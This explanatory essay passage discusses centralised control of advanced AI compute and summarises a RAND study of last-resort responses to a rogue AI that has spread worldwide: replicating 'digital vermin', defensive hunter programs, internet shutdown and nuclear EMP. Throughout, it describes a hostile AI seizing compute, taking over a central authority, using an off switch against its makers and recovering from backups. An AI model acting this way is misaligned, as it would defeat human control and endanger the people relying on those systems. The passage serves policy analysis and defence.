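The most centralised proposals would put the most powerful AI systems under one institution. In *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose an international body that would be the world's only permitted developer of advanced AI. Its member states would share the benefits and enforce a ban on all other advanced development, while narrower AI systems could continue. If the body also held most of the world's best chips, unauthorised agents would have to run on the remaining hardware.

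A similar plan for nuclear technology failed. In 1946, the United States proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and the world later adopted inspections instead. States may be even less willing to hand over compute, because they use the same chips for hospitals, businesses and weapons research.

If such a body were created, whoever controlled it could abuse its powers. An authority that could stop an unauthorised agent on any machine could also stop a newspaper's website or a rival party's software. Member states, companies or its own staff might capture it. Even if the chance of capture were only 1% a year, it would reach about 40% over fifty years. Citizens of a badly governed country can sometimes leave or get help from abroad, but neither would be possible under a world authority with no rivals.

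Concentrated compute would also be an attractive target. An agent that took over the central authority would control all of its compute at once, whereas an agent seizing millions of scattered chips would have to defeat many owners. The authority would probably need its own AI agents, since people couldn't review the programs of millions of tenants, and those agents would have wider access to the world's machines than any others.

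Dividing control can reduce the risk of both abuse and breakdown. Suppose that stopping programs across the whole system requires the approval of any three of five independent bodies, and each has a 10% chance of being corrupt. The chance that at least three are corrupt is 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single body. If each has a 10% chance of being out of action during an emergency, the chance that fewer than three can act is also 0.9%. These figures assume that the bodies fail independently, but a flaw in software that all five use, or pressure from one powerful government on several of them, could make three or more fail at once.

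### Measures of last resort

An authority might also be too weak to recover once an agent had spread. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND study, considers an AI system that has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. It examines three measures that the United States might be able to take alone, quickly and with worldwide effect.

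One proposal is to release programs that would fight the hostile AI on the machines it had occupied. Some of them, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy themselves and use up computing capacity to leave less for the AI. The programs might lose if the AI adapted faster. A built-in off switch would help people regain their machines, but the AI could discover it and use it too. Without one, the defenders would have released another population of programs that took compute and ignored the machines' owners.

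Defensive programs would find the hostile AI and delete it. They would have a clear advantage, because their makers could give them whole data centres while the hostile AI had to find capacity wherever it could. But they might need as much independence as the hostile AI to defeat it, and people could then lose control of them. Vermeer considers defensive programs more likely to work than the other two measures, though still highly speculative.

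Shutting down the internet could stop the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating, but it would be hard to do because the internet has few central points of failure. It has more than a thousand exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as private links and satellites. Control of its main routing and addressing systems is divided among many organisations, and a capable AI might find ways around those systems. Even a successful shutdown would leave existing copies running. People would have to organise their removal without the internet, while the shutdown also disrupted hospitals, banks and emergency services.

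The most extreme measure is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take 50 to 100 explosions. Buildings weaken the pulses, so data centres might survive while the electricity grid failed. The AI might recover from backups sooner than people could restore power. Other nuclear states could mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

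Vermeer concludes that prevention and planning before a crisis are essential. The study considers only measures that one government could take alone, so it leaves out local ones, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, and those that depend on lengthy negotiations with other countries. Its results are therefore weak evidence against cooperation among many owners and governments. If they agreed in advance on who would isolate which networks and switch off which machines, each could act locally as soon as the warning came.
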